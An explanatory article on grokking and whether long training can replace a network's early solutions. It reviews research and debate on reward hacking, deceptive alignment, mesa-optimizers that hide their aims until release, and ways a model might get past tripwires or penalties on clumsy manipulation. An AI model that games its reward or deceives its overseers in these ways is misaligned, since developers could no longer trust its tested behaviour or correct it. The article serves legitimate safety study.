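# Grokking and late-training transitions as evidence about how far gradient descent travels

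## Grokking and the question it raises about training

Grokking is a pattern in the training of some neural networks. The network fits its training examples early, does no better than chance on other examples for a long time, and then, after a hundred or even a thousand times as much training, begins to get those right too. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in January 2022 in small networks learning arithmetic. It is also called delayed generalization, because "generalization" in machine learning usually means success on cases outside the training data. The finding has drawn interest beyond arithmetic because the network seems to replace one way of solving the task with a quite different one, at a point when most engineers would have considered training finished. People who study risks from AI cite it as evidence about how far training can carry a network from the first solution it finds,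 though they disagree about what it shows.

### How a network trains

A neural network calculates an answer by combining an input with adjustable numbers, called weights, through several layers of simple arithmetic. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, studied grokking in a network with 3,216 weights. The most powerful models of 2024 had up to a trillion, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are effectively random too.

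Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number, computed over a set of examples, that is high when the network gives the right answers little probability and close to zero when it gives them nearly all of it. Gradient descent lowers that number in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would reduce the loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that helps:

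$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step length. The usual picture is a walk downhill in fog, where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. The gradient gives the slope underfoot but doesn't show whether there is a deeper valley behind the next ridge.

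Accuracy, the share of questions a network answers correctly, is a cruder measure than loss. A network can answer every training question correctly and still reduce its loss by putting more probability on the right answers. So its weights can keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

Engineers want a network to perform well on data it wasn't trained on, so they hold back some data from training and check the network against it. Most papers call this test data, though some call it validation data. A network that fits its training data well can still do badly on test data, just as a wiggly line through every dot on a chart can miss the next one. This is called overfitting. The usual response, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) explains, is to stop training at about the point where the loss on test data starts to rise.

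In one demonstration, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 1s and 0s to tell whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits don't affect the answer. Early in training, the network had large weights on all thirty digits. This was a memorizing solution, meaning weights that reproduce the training answers without computing the rule. Later, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits fell almost to zero, and the network became accurate on new strings too. It had reached a generalizing solution, meaning weights that compute the rule.

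Engineers also fight overfitting with regularization, a general term for pressure toward simpler solutions. The form that matters most for grokking is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay. The OpenAI group used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$ for most of its runs, so the decay shrank each weight by 0.1 per cent per step. If the gradient does not counteract the decay, about 37 per cent of a weight remains after a thousand steps and almost none after ten thousand.

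Because training runs are long, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a working model that they can test while the run continues.

### The first grokking experiment

The discovery was partly an accident. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review, they left some runs going for days instead of hours. Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference in 2022 that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training. The team took the name from a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for understanding something so completely that the observer merges with it.

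Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks to fill in tables that list the result of an operation on every pair of symbols. One such operation is division on the numbers 0 to 96, in arithmetic that wraps round at 97 as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. One divided by two is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The division table has 9,312 entries, and the researchers trained the network on a random selection of them and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as a bare symbol, with no sign that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations they appeared in. The researchers compare the task to a sudoku. The network was a small transformer, the design that also underlies large language models, with two layers and roughly 400,000 weights.

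A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of that half right in fewer than a thousand steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. At 512 equations per step, a million steps is roughly a hundred thousand passes through the same 4,656 equations. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so the usual rule of stopping when test loss starts to rise would have ended the run near step 100.

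Some evidence suggested that the late solution was more than a better-organized memory. When the team plotted the output weights of networks trained on addition, some plots showed the numbers arranged in a circle, although the data did not explicitly represent them as a cycle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, later worked out the trigonometric calculation that can use such a circle.

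The length of the delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network trained on. The clearest measurements come from another table, which lists the results of combining pairs of rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of that table, each further cut of one per cent in the training data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 per cent, so five such cuts would multiply it by roughly five to eight. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed, and if anything it fell. When the network trained on a large share of the table, the delay mostly disappeared, and training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Grokking in these experiments therefore occurred in a band of data sizes just above the minimum the network needed to learn the rule. For one of the more complicated formulas, the network memorized its training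 data but never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table.

Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried. With it, the network needed less than half as much data to generalize as it did with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights back toward their random starting values instead of toward zero also helped, though less. They left weight decay out of the well-known million-step run to show how late generalization can begin.

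Other groups have found the role of weight decay less clear. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization in their networks. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the string task and found four outcomes as they increased weight decay: memorization without generalization, grokking, generalization with no delay, and no learning at all. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved for a very simple model that grokking does not require weight decay and that too much can prevent it. They still treat the length of the delay as an open question, nearly five years after the first report of grokking.

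It is also unclear whether the new solution always replaces the old one. Power and colleagues swapped up to 3,000 of the training answers for wrong ones. The networks fitted both the right and the wrong answers, and with up to 1,000 wrong answers they generalized almost as well as before, so the same weights could hold both a rule and a list of exceptions. But in a similar test by a University of Maryland team, described in Quanta Magazine, the network dropped the false answers it had memorized once it had grokked, and gave the true ones.

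### Reward and exploits

The arithmetic networks learned from examples with known answers. Much of the concern about AI risk is about reinforcement learning, in which the network (often called an agent) acts and then receives a number, the reward, for the outcome. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Developers also use this method on language models, for example by rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests. An important difference from the arithmetic case is that the agent receives reward only for what it does, so training includes no reward for an action it never tries.

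The reward is a stand-in for what the designers want and can differ from it. For example, a model could pass the tests by writing a program that recognizes them and prints the expected results. This is an exploit, or reward hack, meaning a way of earning reward or low loss that the designers did not intend. In their introduction, Nanda and colleagues give reward hacking as an example of behaviour that can appear abruptly, citing a 2022 result by Pan and colleagues in which 30 per cent more parameters were enough to cause it. However, that result concerns the size of a model rather than the length of its training, which is the concern in grokking.

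### The dispute

Gradient descent takes small downhill steps, each depending only on the slope at the current weights. This raises the question of whether a network stays with the first workable solution it finds or can end at one of a different kind. Step size alone does not answer it, because a million steps of a thousandth each add up to a thousand if they all point the same way and to almost nothing if they cancel. After the first grokking results, the AI researcher Hattie Zhou, who was not involved in the work, asked in MIT Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

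The answer matters for safety because developers examine models while they are still in training. Suppose a checkpoint from halfway through a run shows no sign of gaming its reward. If training stays close to its early solutions, the finished model probably won't game its reward either, and efforts to shape a model's habits early should last. If long training can replace those solutions, the model may still learn to game its reward later in the run. The same concern applies to grokking and to any other late transition, meaning a qualitative change in how a model solves its task after its performance seemed to have settled.

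One view is that training finds only nearby solutions. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines an AI that has earned its rewards by picking up trash and then learns of a button that would deliver reward directly. He argues that the AI has no particular reason to press the button, because nothing in its training has reinforced thoughts of getting reward for its own sake.

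A rival view is that long training can take a model far from its early solutions. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) describe how a component that arises late, in a transition like grokking, might destroy earlier ones, along with any safety properties that depended on them and had looked stable. They are mostly agnostic about whether training works this way. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* puts the burden of proof on those who expect a powerful model not to game its training, because they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short.

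Others hold that grokking is little evidence about exploits or large models. The networks are tiny, the task is narrow, and the solution that the networks learned late in the arithmetic experiments was the one the researchers had hoped for. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what today's networks do.

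Part of the disagreement is about the arithmetic experiments. Test accuracy jumped, but the solution behind it may have developed gradually over a long time. It is also uncertain what drives further change in a network once it has fitted its training data, and whether the same cause operates in other kinds of training. The word "far" is ambiguous too, because the weights can move a long way without changing the network's behaviour, or move modestly and change what it computes.

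The remaining disagreements are about large language models, the systems people worry about. It is unclear whether these models go through late transitions of this sort, whether such transitions would lead to exploits, and whether tests on an early checkpoint would give any warning.

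## The view that training finds only nearby solutions

The case for this view starts from the fact that gradient descent only adjusts the weights a network already has, rather than comparing many possible networks and picking the best. Turner acknowledges in a footnote that training can produce an image classifier from random weights, but he writes that the refinements are "local in parameter-space, and dependent on the existing weights" (parameters here are weights). On this view, if an AI never thinks about getting reward, training has no such thoughts to strengthen.

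A critic commenting on Turner's essay answered his point about noise by observing that a random network does not think about the meanings of words either, yet language models learn to. The critic expected that once a system understands the world well, policies that choose actions for the reward they will bring will tend to outscore policies that simply try to do the task, and gradient descent will come to favour them. Turner agreed that his essay alone might leave a reader wondering how training teaches a network anything, but he still held that each change is local. Both could be right, because many local changes can add up to a large one. Whether training finds only nearby solutions therefore depends a good deal on what "nearby" means.

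### Three meanings of "nearby"

In the simplest sense, a solution is nearby when its weights are close to the starting weights. This means that the distance $\lVert w_T - w_0 \rVert$ between the starting weights $w_0$ and the weights $w_T$ after $T$ steps is small compared with $\lVert w_0 \rVert$, the size of the starting weights.

Closeness in behaviour is a separate property. It means that the finished network responds to inputs much as an early checkpoint did, including inputs outside the training data.

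People also call a solution nearby when training can reach it by a path on which every step lowers the loss or raises the reward. Such a path can end far from where it started. The definition excludes only solutions that training cannot reach without getting worse for a while.

The arguments for this view are mostly about weights or training paths, while developers who test a checkpoint want to know about behaviour. Without a further step linking weights or paths to behaviour, the arguments are not grounds for confidence in the finished model.

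### Very wide networks

The best support for closeness in the weights comes from the theory of very wide networks, which have a great many units in each layer. Consider a network with a single layer of $m$ units, each with one adjustable weight:

$$f(x; w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \, \phi(w_j x)$$

The input $x$ is a number, $\phi$ is the smooth function that every unit applies, and each $a_j$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random and then held fixed. The starting weights are random numbers of about size 1. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ keeps the output at an ordinary size, because $m$ terms with random signs add up to roughly $\sqrt{m}$.

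Suppose training has to change the output of a network with $m$ units by 1. The output changes with each weight at a slope of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If every weight moves by a small amount $\delta$ in whichever direction helps, the effects add up to a total change of about $m \times \delta \times 1/\sqrt{m} = \delta\sqrt{m}$, so a move of $\delta = 1/\sqrt{m}$ is enough. With a million units, each weight shifts by about 0.001, and the weight vector moves a distance of about 1 from a starting size of about 1,000. Fitting more examples requires moving farther, but for a given set of data, the distance shrinks relative to the size of the weights as the network gets wider.

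Over such short distances, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

In the example, the output changes by 1, and the approximation leaves out a correction of about $1/m$, or one millionth. The gradient $\nabla f(x; w_0)$ depends only on the input and the random starting weights, so it acts as a list of a million features that are fixed before training. Training only adjusts how much each feature counts, much as ordinary regression does.

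Fixed features also determine how learning from one example affects the answer to another. When a gradient step corrects the output on $x'$, the output on $x$ changes in proportion to

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot \nabla f(x'; w_0)$$

which measures how alike the two inputs look to the untrained network. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named this quantity the neural tangent kernel and proved that, in the limit of infinite width, it stays constant throughout training. If engineers use squared error as the loss and no weight decay, gradient descent on the straight-line version ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, out of all those that fit the data. It would be hard to ask for a more literal sense of "nearby".

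Later that year Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach named this regime lazy training. They also showed that it results from the scale of the network's output rather than its width, so it can occur in narrow networks and be avoided in wide ones. In their experiments, standard image-recognition networks did worse when trained lazily, and they thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the successes of neural networks on hard tasks. Lazy training also cannot explain the circles that Power and colleagues found in trained arithmetic networks, because the circles had to form in weights that began as random numbers, which could not have happened if the weights had hardly moved. In one account of grokking, the network begins with lazy training and later switches to rich training, in which its features change.

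The alignment researcher Quintin Pope offers evidence from more ordinary networks in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast on which Yudkowsky argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope cites an experiment that trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers, and others that stitched together parts of separately trained models. He concludes that the training data and the learning process leave little room for variation in the resulting mind.

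That is evidence that finished networks resemble one another, but not that a finished network resembles its own earlier checkpoints, which is what a developer halfway through a run needs to know. Moving in only 40 directions limits where a network can go, but not how far. Pope's point about data is more useful here. Developers train language models on human text before they apply reinforcement learning, so for that later stage "nearby" means near a model that already imitates people. The reinforcement stage was relatively small when he wrote, but developers have since made it a much larger part of training, which gives a model more opportunity to move away from that starting point.

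### The continuity argument

In the Cold Takes essay, Ajeya Cotra imagines developers training one large model on many tasks, from software development to novel-writing, with rewards from human feedback and other measures of performance. She fears that such a model will learn to play the training game, doing whatever earns high reward, including deceiving its supervisors. A commenter on the essay took up her request for stronger arguments that harmless behaviour comes naturally enough to gradient descent to outweigh the extra reward that gaming would bring.

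The commenter described gradient descent as "a local search method over programs", which follows a nearly continuous path from a random program to one that no small change would improve. The argument assumes that measured skill at any task varies continuously with the weights, which the commenter thought was approximately true of almost every task researchers had studied. Manipulating people is a skill, so by this argument a model that can fool careful supervisors must develop from one that can fool only careless ones. The commenter called this earlier model an "incompetent manipulator".

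Developers can penalize any evidence of incompetent manipulation, set traps that tempt a model to cheat where they can see it, and mix in a few very careful supervisors at random. If the incompetent manipulator then earns less reward than a random network, gradient descent will not move towards it, and so will never reach the competent manipulator. The commenter expected that a continuous path to a straightforwardly helpful model exists, though training might have great difficulty finding it.

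Let $s(w)$ be the manipulative skill of a network with weights $w$. Suppose training starts with skill below $a$, and every network with skill between $a$ and $b$ earns less reward than the starting network. If skill changes continuously, any path to a skill above $b$ must pass through the values between $a$ and $b$, where reward is lower than at the start. A path on which reward never falls therefore cannot reach a skill above $b$.

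The post *Why does gradient descent always work on neural networks?* gives a reason to expect few barriers in large networks. Training gets stuck only where every direction leads uphill, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had 175 billion weights and so a vast number of directions to try. The post's analogy is that "in 4 dimensions, you can walk through walls." If each direction had an even and independent chance of leading uphill, only about one point in $10^{968}$ would be a dead end even in the network of 3,216 weights that Pearce and colleagues studied. The directions are not independent, so the true chance is higher, but the point about large networks stands. It does not defeat the continuity argument, because if every incompetent manipulator is penalized, no direction leads around the penalty.

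The argument requires the penalty to cover every incompetent manipulator, which is demanding. Reward depends on everything a model does, so an update that makes it a much better programmer and slightly manipulative may still increase reward. The commenter admitted that virtually nobody was then doing the safety work the argument calls for. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra expects this style of training to end in an AI takeover even if developers test for unintended behaviour and change the training to remove it.

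Another participant in the discussion objected to the assumption. A skill can be mathematically continuous and still rise very steeply. If manipulative skill passes from $a$ to $b$ over a distance shorter than one training step, a single step can carry the network across the penalized region. The objector thought steep slopes especially likely in models with memory, since these do much of their learning outside gradient descent. The original commenter conceded much of this, writing "I certainly wouldn't bet the light cone on that assumption!" (the light cone being everything the future could affect). But the commenter would still have found it very surprising if one gradient step produced a large gain in ability, and wanted to see experiments.

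Another reply is that even if skills grow smoothly, a model may not use a skill as soon as it has it. Early in training, a model might acquire a crude picture of its situation and a general ability to plan for reward. Training on ordinary tasks would then improve its knowledge of psychology and its persuasiveness, since both help it explain a difficult scientific subject to someone who has misunderstood it. The model would sometimes consider deceiving people but decide against it, correctly judging that it would get caught. Once its odds improved enough, it would deceive people for the first time, and do so skillfully, so developers would never have had a clumsy attempt to punish.

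This seems to me the more damaging of the two replies, because even if the mathematics is correct, the penalty may have nothing to act on.

The scenario assumes that the model is trying to get reward, which Turner doubts, and the person who proposed the scenario found that assumption hard to assess. A model might also try deception during harmless practice episodes, earn reward for it, and learn the habit that way.

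*Continuity Assumptions* draws a more modest conclusion from smooth progress. In its toy example, developers constantly watch a large model's performance on tripwires, which are tasks that test for deception, while training continues. Developers should then get some warning from models of intermediate ability, and more than one attempt at making a model safe. Tripwires face the same difficulty if a model rejects deception until it is good at it. The person who proposed that scenario thought developers would have a better chance if they could read the model's reasoning and catch it rejecting deception only because of the risk. A participant in a related discussion also pointed out that two abilities can both grow smoothly and the dangerous one can still arrive before the useful one.

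### A training process that does not think back

Yudkowsky recommends that AI researchers adopt a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail when someone is trying to break it. Pope objects that this habit suits fields that have an attacker, whereas in training a model "there's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise." A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer system soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time keeps doing so, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it.

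He argues that training strengthens whatever the learner did that led to reward. People come to like ice cream only because they eat some and their built-in reward circuits respond. He therefore advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, but he does not claim this is easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

A commenter closer to Yudkowsky's position agreed that training does not plot against anyone, describing it as a search for a program that scores well on a particular loss function and set of training data. The commenter thought that most choices of loss function and data would miss the narrow target of an AI with the right aims. The resulting AI might plot against people, so developers need the security mindset when they choose what to train on. They may also not know which behaviour to exclude. Similarly, nobody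 could have told from the foods available to early humans whether they had a taste for nourishing food or a taste that ice cream would satisfy even better.

Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. He denies that the mere possibility of one makes the training process adversarial. He is right, but a neutral process does not protect against exploits, because gradient descent strengthens an accidental exploit as readily as an intended skill. His own example of progress is RoBERTa, a language model that, with more general training on text, went from relying on shortcuts in a small set of examples to using the appropriate linguistic rule. This fits poorly with the idea that behaviour stays close to where it began, because more training changed the kind of solution the model used.

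### A slow path downhill

Grokking looks like trouble for this view, since a network that had memorized a list of answers ends up computing a rule. The natural defence is that the network got there without a leap. The weight decay rule is the same as ordinary gradient descent on

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

which is the training loss plus a charge for large weights. A network that has fitted its training data can go on reducing this sum for a very long time. Test loss plays no part in the sum, so it can rise and then fall while the network moves steadily downhill. Even without weight decay, the training loss alone can keep falling. On this reading, the memorizing and generalizing solutions are two places on one long slope, and the delay is the time it takes to walk between them.

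If this reading is right, checkpoints from before the jump in test accuracy should already contain a partly built version of the rule, which researchers can check. But a network that recites answers behaves very differently on new questions from one that computes them. A defender who accepts this account can therefore no longer say that training keeps behaviour close to its early form, only that each step improves the training objective.

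The continuity argument still holds after that concession, because it depends on a penalty for the half-formed skill, and nobody penalized the arithmetic networks for a half-formed rule. Where developers have set no such penalty, gradient descent can improve gradually toward an exploit that earns slightly more reward at each stage of its development, as it did toward the rule for division.

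## The view that long training can leave early solutions far behind

If many small training steps can replace a network's memorized answers with a general rule, they might also undo something that developers wanted to keep. People who take this possibility seriously think that a weak pressure, kept up for long enough, can rebuild a network that already does its task well. This view is compatible with gradient descent working locally.

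### High and low path dependence

Alignment researchers often discuss this in terms of path dependence, meaning how strongly the final model depends on the order and details of its training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes. At the high extreme, the outcome depends on which circuits the network learns early, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. These circuits differ from run to run, training never deletes them, and the model's broad character stays roughly constant late in training even if it becomes much more capable. At the low extreme, similar runs end in much the same place, regardless of the order in which they learned things. Late training often changes the model's character drastically, and powerful new circuits replace clumsy old ones.

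Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate this with diagrams of a network's components. In one, an early component A favours C, an early component B favours D, and a network can have C or D but not both. Suppose that C makes a model corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from its developers, and that D makes it deceptive. Developers who find C in the next-to-last phase then know how the finished model will behave. In another diagram, a component E arises at the end and destroys both C and D. Developers who had correctly found C would still lose the safety it provided.

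The two diagrams could describe the same network. Hebbar and Hubinger remark that the first diagram might contain a grokking-like path from one apparent end state to the other, but that training stops before the network takes it. Training the network for longer could therefore change the conclusion from high path dependence to low.

One possibility they raise is that E is "general intelligence circuitry" that develops late and wipes out many earlier circuits because it handles more cases with each weight. They offer no evidence that this happens, and they remain mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth.

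Their single scale combines how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one with how well one run predicts another, and the two may be unrelated. The worry about late replacement depends only on the half-trained model being a poor guide to the finished one. If one run still predicts another, developers could train one copy to the end, study it, and expect the next run to turn out much the same, provided that studying the finished copy is safe and reveals what they need to know.

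### Evidence that early training leaves a mark

Most of the evidence readers offered in the comments pointed to high path dependence. One reader cited work on "ossification", in which earlier training makes a network harder to retrain. Another noted that repeating a reinforcement learning run with a different random seed often gives quite different results.

A third commenter described a small experiment with a network 500 units wide. The commenter trained it for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, then removed the penalty. For at least 5,000 more steps, the network kept a different solution from the one that training without the penalty from the start produces.

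This was a reply to someone who would have bet strongly on "basically no path dependence" for most current designs, because training results are so repeatable. The two turned out to agree on most of the facts, including that nearly every random start might lead to the same end state while a simple nudge could produce an outcome that would otherwise occur once in a quadrillion runs. They differed on whether to call that path dependence. The possibility of such a nudge matters to developers who want an early intervention to last.

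Later experiments support the idea that early events matter, though not equally in every network. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training send otherwise identical runs toward distinct solutions, and that this sensitivity fades rapidly as training goes on. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used training data that fitted two rules equally well. LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, consistently learned one of the rules, while transformers learned different rules depending on their settings and random starts.

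The strongest evidence against the view that long training erases history comes from Mutlu (2026), *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*. Mutlu started pairs of image networks from identical weights, taught them the same tasks in opposite orders, and then trained both in the same way for 50,000 more updates. Afterward, the two networks in a pair performed similarly but still differed internally. The difference shrank somewhat when Mutlu replaced the usual unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, with one that always passes on a small signal. This fits the explanation that some units get stuck, since a unit that outputs zero on every example receives no gradient and so cannot recover, however long training lasts.

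### A planner that displaces a memory

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* makes the most specific argument from grokking to danger. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network, or part of one, that itself searches for actions that achieve some objective. Gradient descent is the outer optimizer, and its objective may differ from the mesa-optimizer's.

The post imagines training an agent by reinforcement until it has memorized a very complicated optimal policy, meaning the best action in every situation it meets, and then continuing to train. A circuit that notices regularities and makes plans could be much simpler than the whole memorized policy. At first it might find the best action only in a few straightforward situations. But regularization would favour letting it take over in those situations, or "handing over the wheel", whenever

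$$C(\pi_S) > C(P) + C(S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of situations, $C(\pi_S)$ is the complexity of the memorized policy in them, $C(P)$ is the complexity of the planner, and $C(S)$ is the complexity of specifying when the planner should act. Suppose that memorizing 100 situations takes 500 units of complexity, a planner takes 300, and recognizing the situations takes 50. Using the planner in these situations instead saves 150 units. Using it in another 100 situations like these saves 450, because the planner already exists, so control could pass to it faster and faster.

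Because training selects the planner only for matching the best actions, its other preferences are arbitrary. If it greatly outperforms the circuits around it, it may have spare computation, which it might use to work out training's selection criterion and behave accordingly until training ends. In the post's closing story, the developers release the model, and the planner detects that the problems have changed and selection has stopped, then begins to pursue its own aims.

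Experiments support only part of this argument. They show that small networks replace memorized answers with a simpler rule and that weight decay can drive the change, but everything specific to planners is conjecture.

Agents in rich environments may never memorize an optimal policy, because they encounter too many situations. The post partly avoids this problem by suggesting that large models could grok many things at once, well before they overfit.

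It is also unclear that a planner would be the simplest replacement for a giant table of answers. Many solutions are simpler than such a table, and a collection of good rules of thumb might be one of them. Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, and the solution with the smallest weights need not have the shortest description. In a network that processes its input in one pass, each round of search needs its own layers, so a loop that a programmer can write in one line could require a great many weights. This objection is weaker for models that reason in writing, because they reuse the same weights for every word.

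The inequality also applies only to finished planners. In the example, half a planner might add 150 units of weight penalty and save none, so weight decay would push against building it. The first half would have to be useful by itself, or arise for some other reason.

The claim about arbitrary preferences is stronger. Training data do not fully determine behaviour on other inputs, since transformers have learned different rules from the same ambiguous data. But the arithmetic networks are an awkward precedent for the claim, because the simplest rule that fitted their data was also the true one. Results from arithmetic cannot settle whether the simplest goal that fits a training process is also the intended one.

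The post uses an analogy with human evolution to account for the planner's spare ability. Our ancestors went from small tribes to a global civilization very quickly once they could accumulate knowledge across generations. Evolution was too slow to respond, whereas gradient descent keeps adjusting a network throughout training, and weight decay gradually removes machinery that does not help with the task. The analogy fits better after the network is released, when these adjustments stop.

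Lawrence Chan, who worked with Nanda on the 2023 study of grokking, replied to the post that grokking does not provide a mechanism for this, because the experiments that produce it differ materially from the training of large language models. He thought grokking hinted at something more fundamental, which is that simple solutions that generalize often exist but require many components to line up, and that regularization favours them once there is enough data. On this account, later solutions could still replace early ones, but there is no particular reason to expect a planner.

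### Abilities that arrive abruptly

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had already drawn a more modest warning from their 2022 analysis of a grokked network. Many circuits have parts that are useful only in combination, so at first improving any one part does little to lower the loss. As each part improves, the others become more useful, and the circuit forms at an accelerating rate.

A toy example shows the effect. Let a skill equal the product $ab$ of two weights, and let the loss be

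$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

With very small steps, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $b(1-ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(1-ab)$, so each weight grows slowly while the other is small. If both start at 0.001, the skill stays below 1 per cent for the first half of the time it takes to reach 99 per cent. It then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in less than a quarter of that time. The skill grows continuously, but developers who tested a few widely spaced checkpoints could easily see no skill in one and nearly complete skill in the next.

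Nanda and Lieberum reasoned that if most circuits form this way, dangerous abilities might too, such as deception and situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is an AI in training). Testing for deception throughout training could work if a model first deceives badly, but would fail if the model went rapidly from not trying to deceive to deceiving extremely well. Critics found the same weakness in the plan to penalize incompetent manipulators.

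They called the idea highly speculative. Even if individual circuits form abruptly, an ability such as deception may still develop gradually, because it may depend on many circuits that form at different times. The warning is also about a model's abilities, while the planner argument is about its goals.

### Deceptive alignment in both cases

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) connects path dependence to a model's goals. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Hubinger assumes training varied enough that any model that does well must fully understand what the developers want. Such a model could have the developers' goal built in, or aim to find out what they want and do it, or be deceptive. All three would behave the same in training, so the outcome depends on which one the training process favours.

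With high path dependence, Hubinger asks which kind of model is easiest to reach. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Perfecting such substitutes, or a model's idea of whose wishes to follow, takes many steps with diminishing returns. But Hubinger argues that once a model understands its training, extending its rough goals into the long term gives it a reason to do everything the developers want for now. This one short change greatly improves performance. Afterwards the goals hardly affect performance, so gradient descent no longer corrects them.

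For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger asks which model is simplest. The models he compares all need a similar understanding of the world and a similar ability to plan, so he compares only their goals. A complicated intended goal takes a long description, whereas a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal. Deception requires extra reasoning each time the model acts, and a training process that favoured speed would penalize this. But Hubinger thinks that favouring speed strongly would make models generalize badly.

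The simplicity comparison between deceptive and honest models is debatable. To imitate a good model, a deceptive one must also locate the developers' wishes within its understanding of the world. An honest model could use whatever locates those wishes as its goal, with little added complexity.

Hubinger's best guess is that training leads to deception whether path dependence is high or low, and he leans slightly toward low. He cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network ends at the exact algorithm whatever happens during the long delay. This holds only for the general kind of algorithm, since the networks that Nanda studied all used waves to do modular addition but used different frequencies in different runs. In a footnote, Hubinger agrees with a questioner that weight decay mostly drives grokking, though the best-known run by Power and colleagues had none.

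Grokking bears on the argument most directly through an exception he makes in passing. He says that training stops changing a deceptive model's goals, except through regularization. The arithmetic networks show that regularization can rebuild a network that already has a perfect score. If honest and deceptive models perform equally well, regularization could eventually favour one over the other because of a slight difference in their weights. It could replace a deceptive solution as readily as an honest one, so low path dependence is a problem only if training favours the deceptive solution.

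### What the view requires

The pessimistic conclusion follows only if late replacement is common. It clearly happens in at least some cases, including the arithmetic networks that dropped their memorized false answers after grokking. Doshi et al. (2024), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, found that with regularization this unlearning is a separate stage, in which training accuracy falls suddenly from 100 per cent to $100(1-\xi)$ per cent, where $\xi$ is the share of false answers. If a fifth of the answers were false, accuracy would end at 80 per cent. The late change removed behaviour that the training data still rewarded, because the gain from a simpler solution was greater.

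Useful behaviour can also disappear during long training. *Learning to grok* trained transformers on some modular arithmetic tasks and tested them on others. Networks deeper than two blocks learned to handle the unfamiliar tasks but lost the ability with more training, so the researchers had to stop training early to keep it. But researchers often choose small tasks like these because they show transitions clearly, which makes them a poor guide to how common transitions are. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers also have no agreed test for separating the effects of the path through the weights from those of data order and the optimizer's record of past gradients.

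The view also requires late replacement to affect goals as well as skills. The arithmetic networks had no goals in any interesting sense, and the evidence from language models is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training early on stories about AI misbehaviour tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In *Value Drifts* (2025), however, the values that models acquired in an early stage of fine-tuning mostly survived the next stage. Developers changed the training material between stages in those experiments, whereas in grokking it stays the same, so neither result directly tests whether a goal can be replaced while the objective is constant.

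Reinforcement learning may make early choices especially durable, because an agent's actions determine what it learns from next. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the final solution can depend heavily on the strategies the model tries first. These dynamics might preserve good early habits as well as bad ones. Reward also usually doesn't depend on the reasoning behind an action, so a good action done for a bad reason is reinforced as much as one done for a good reason.

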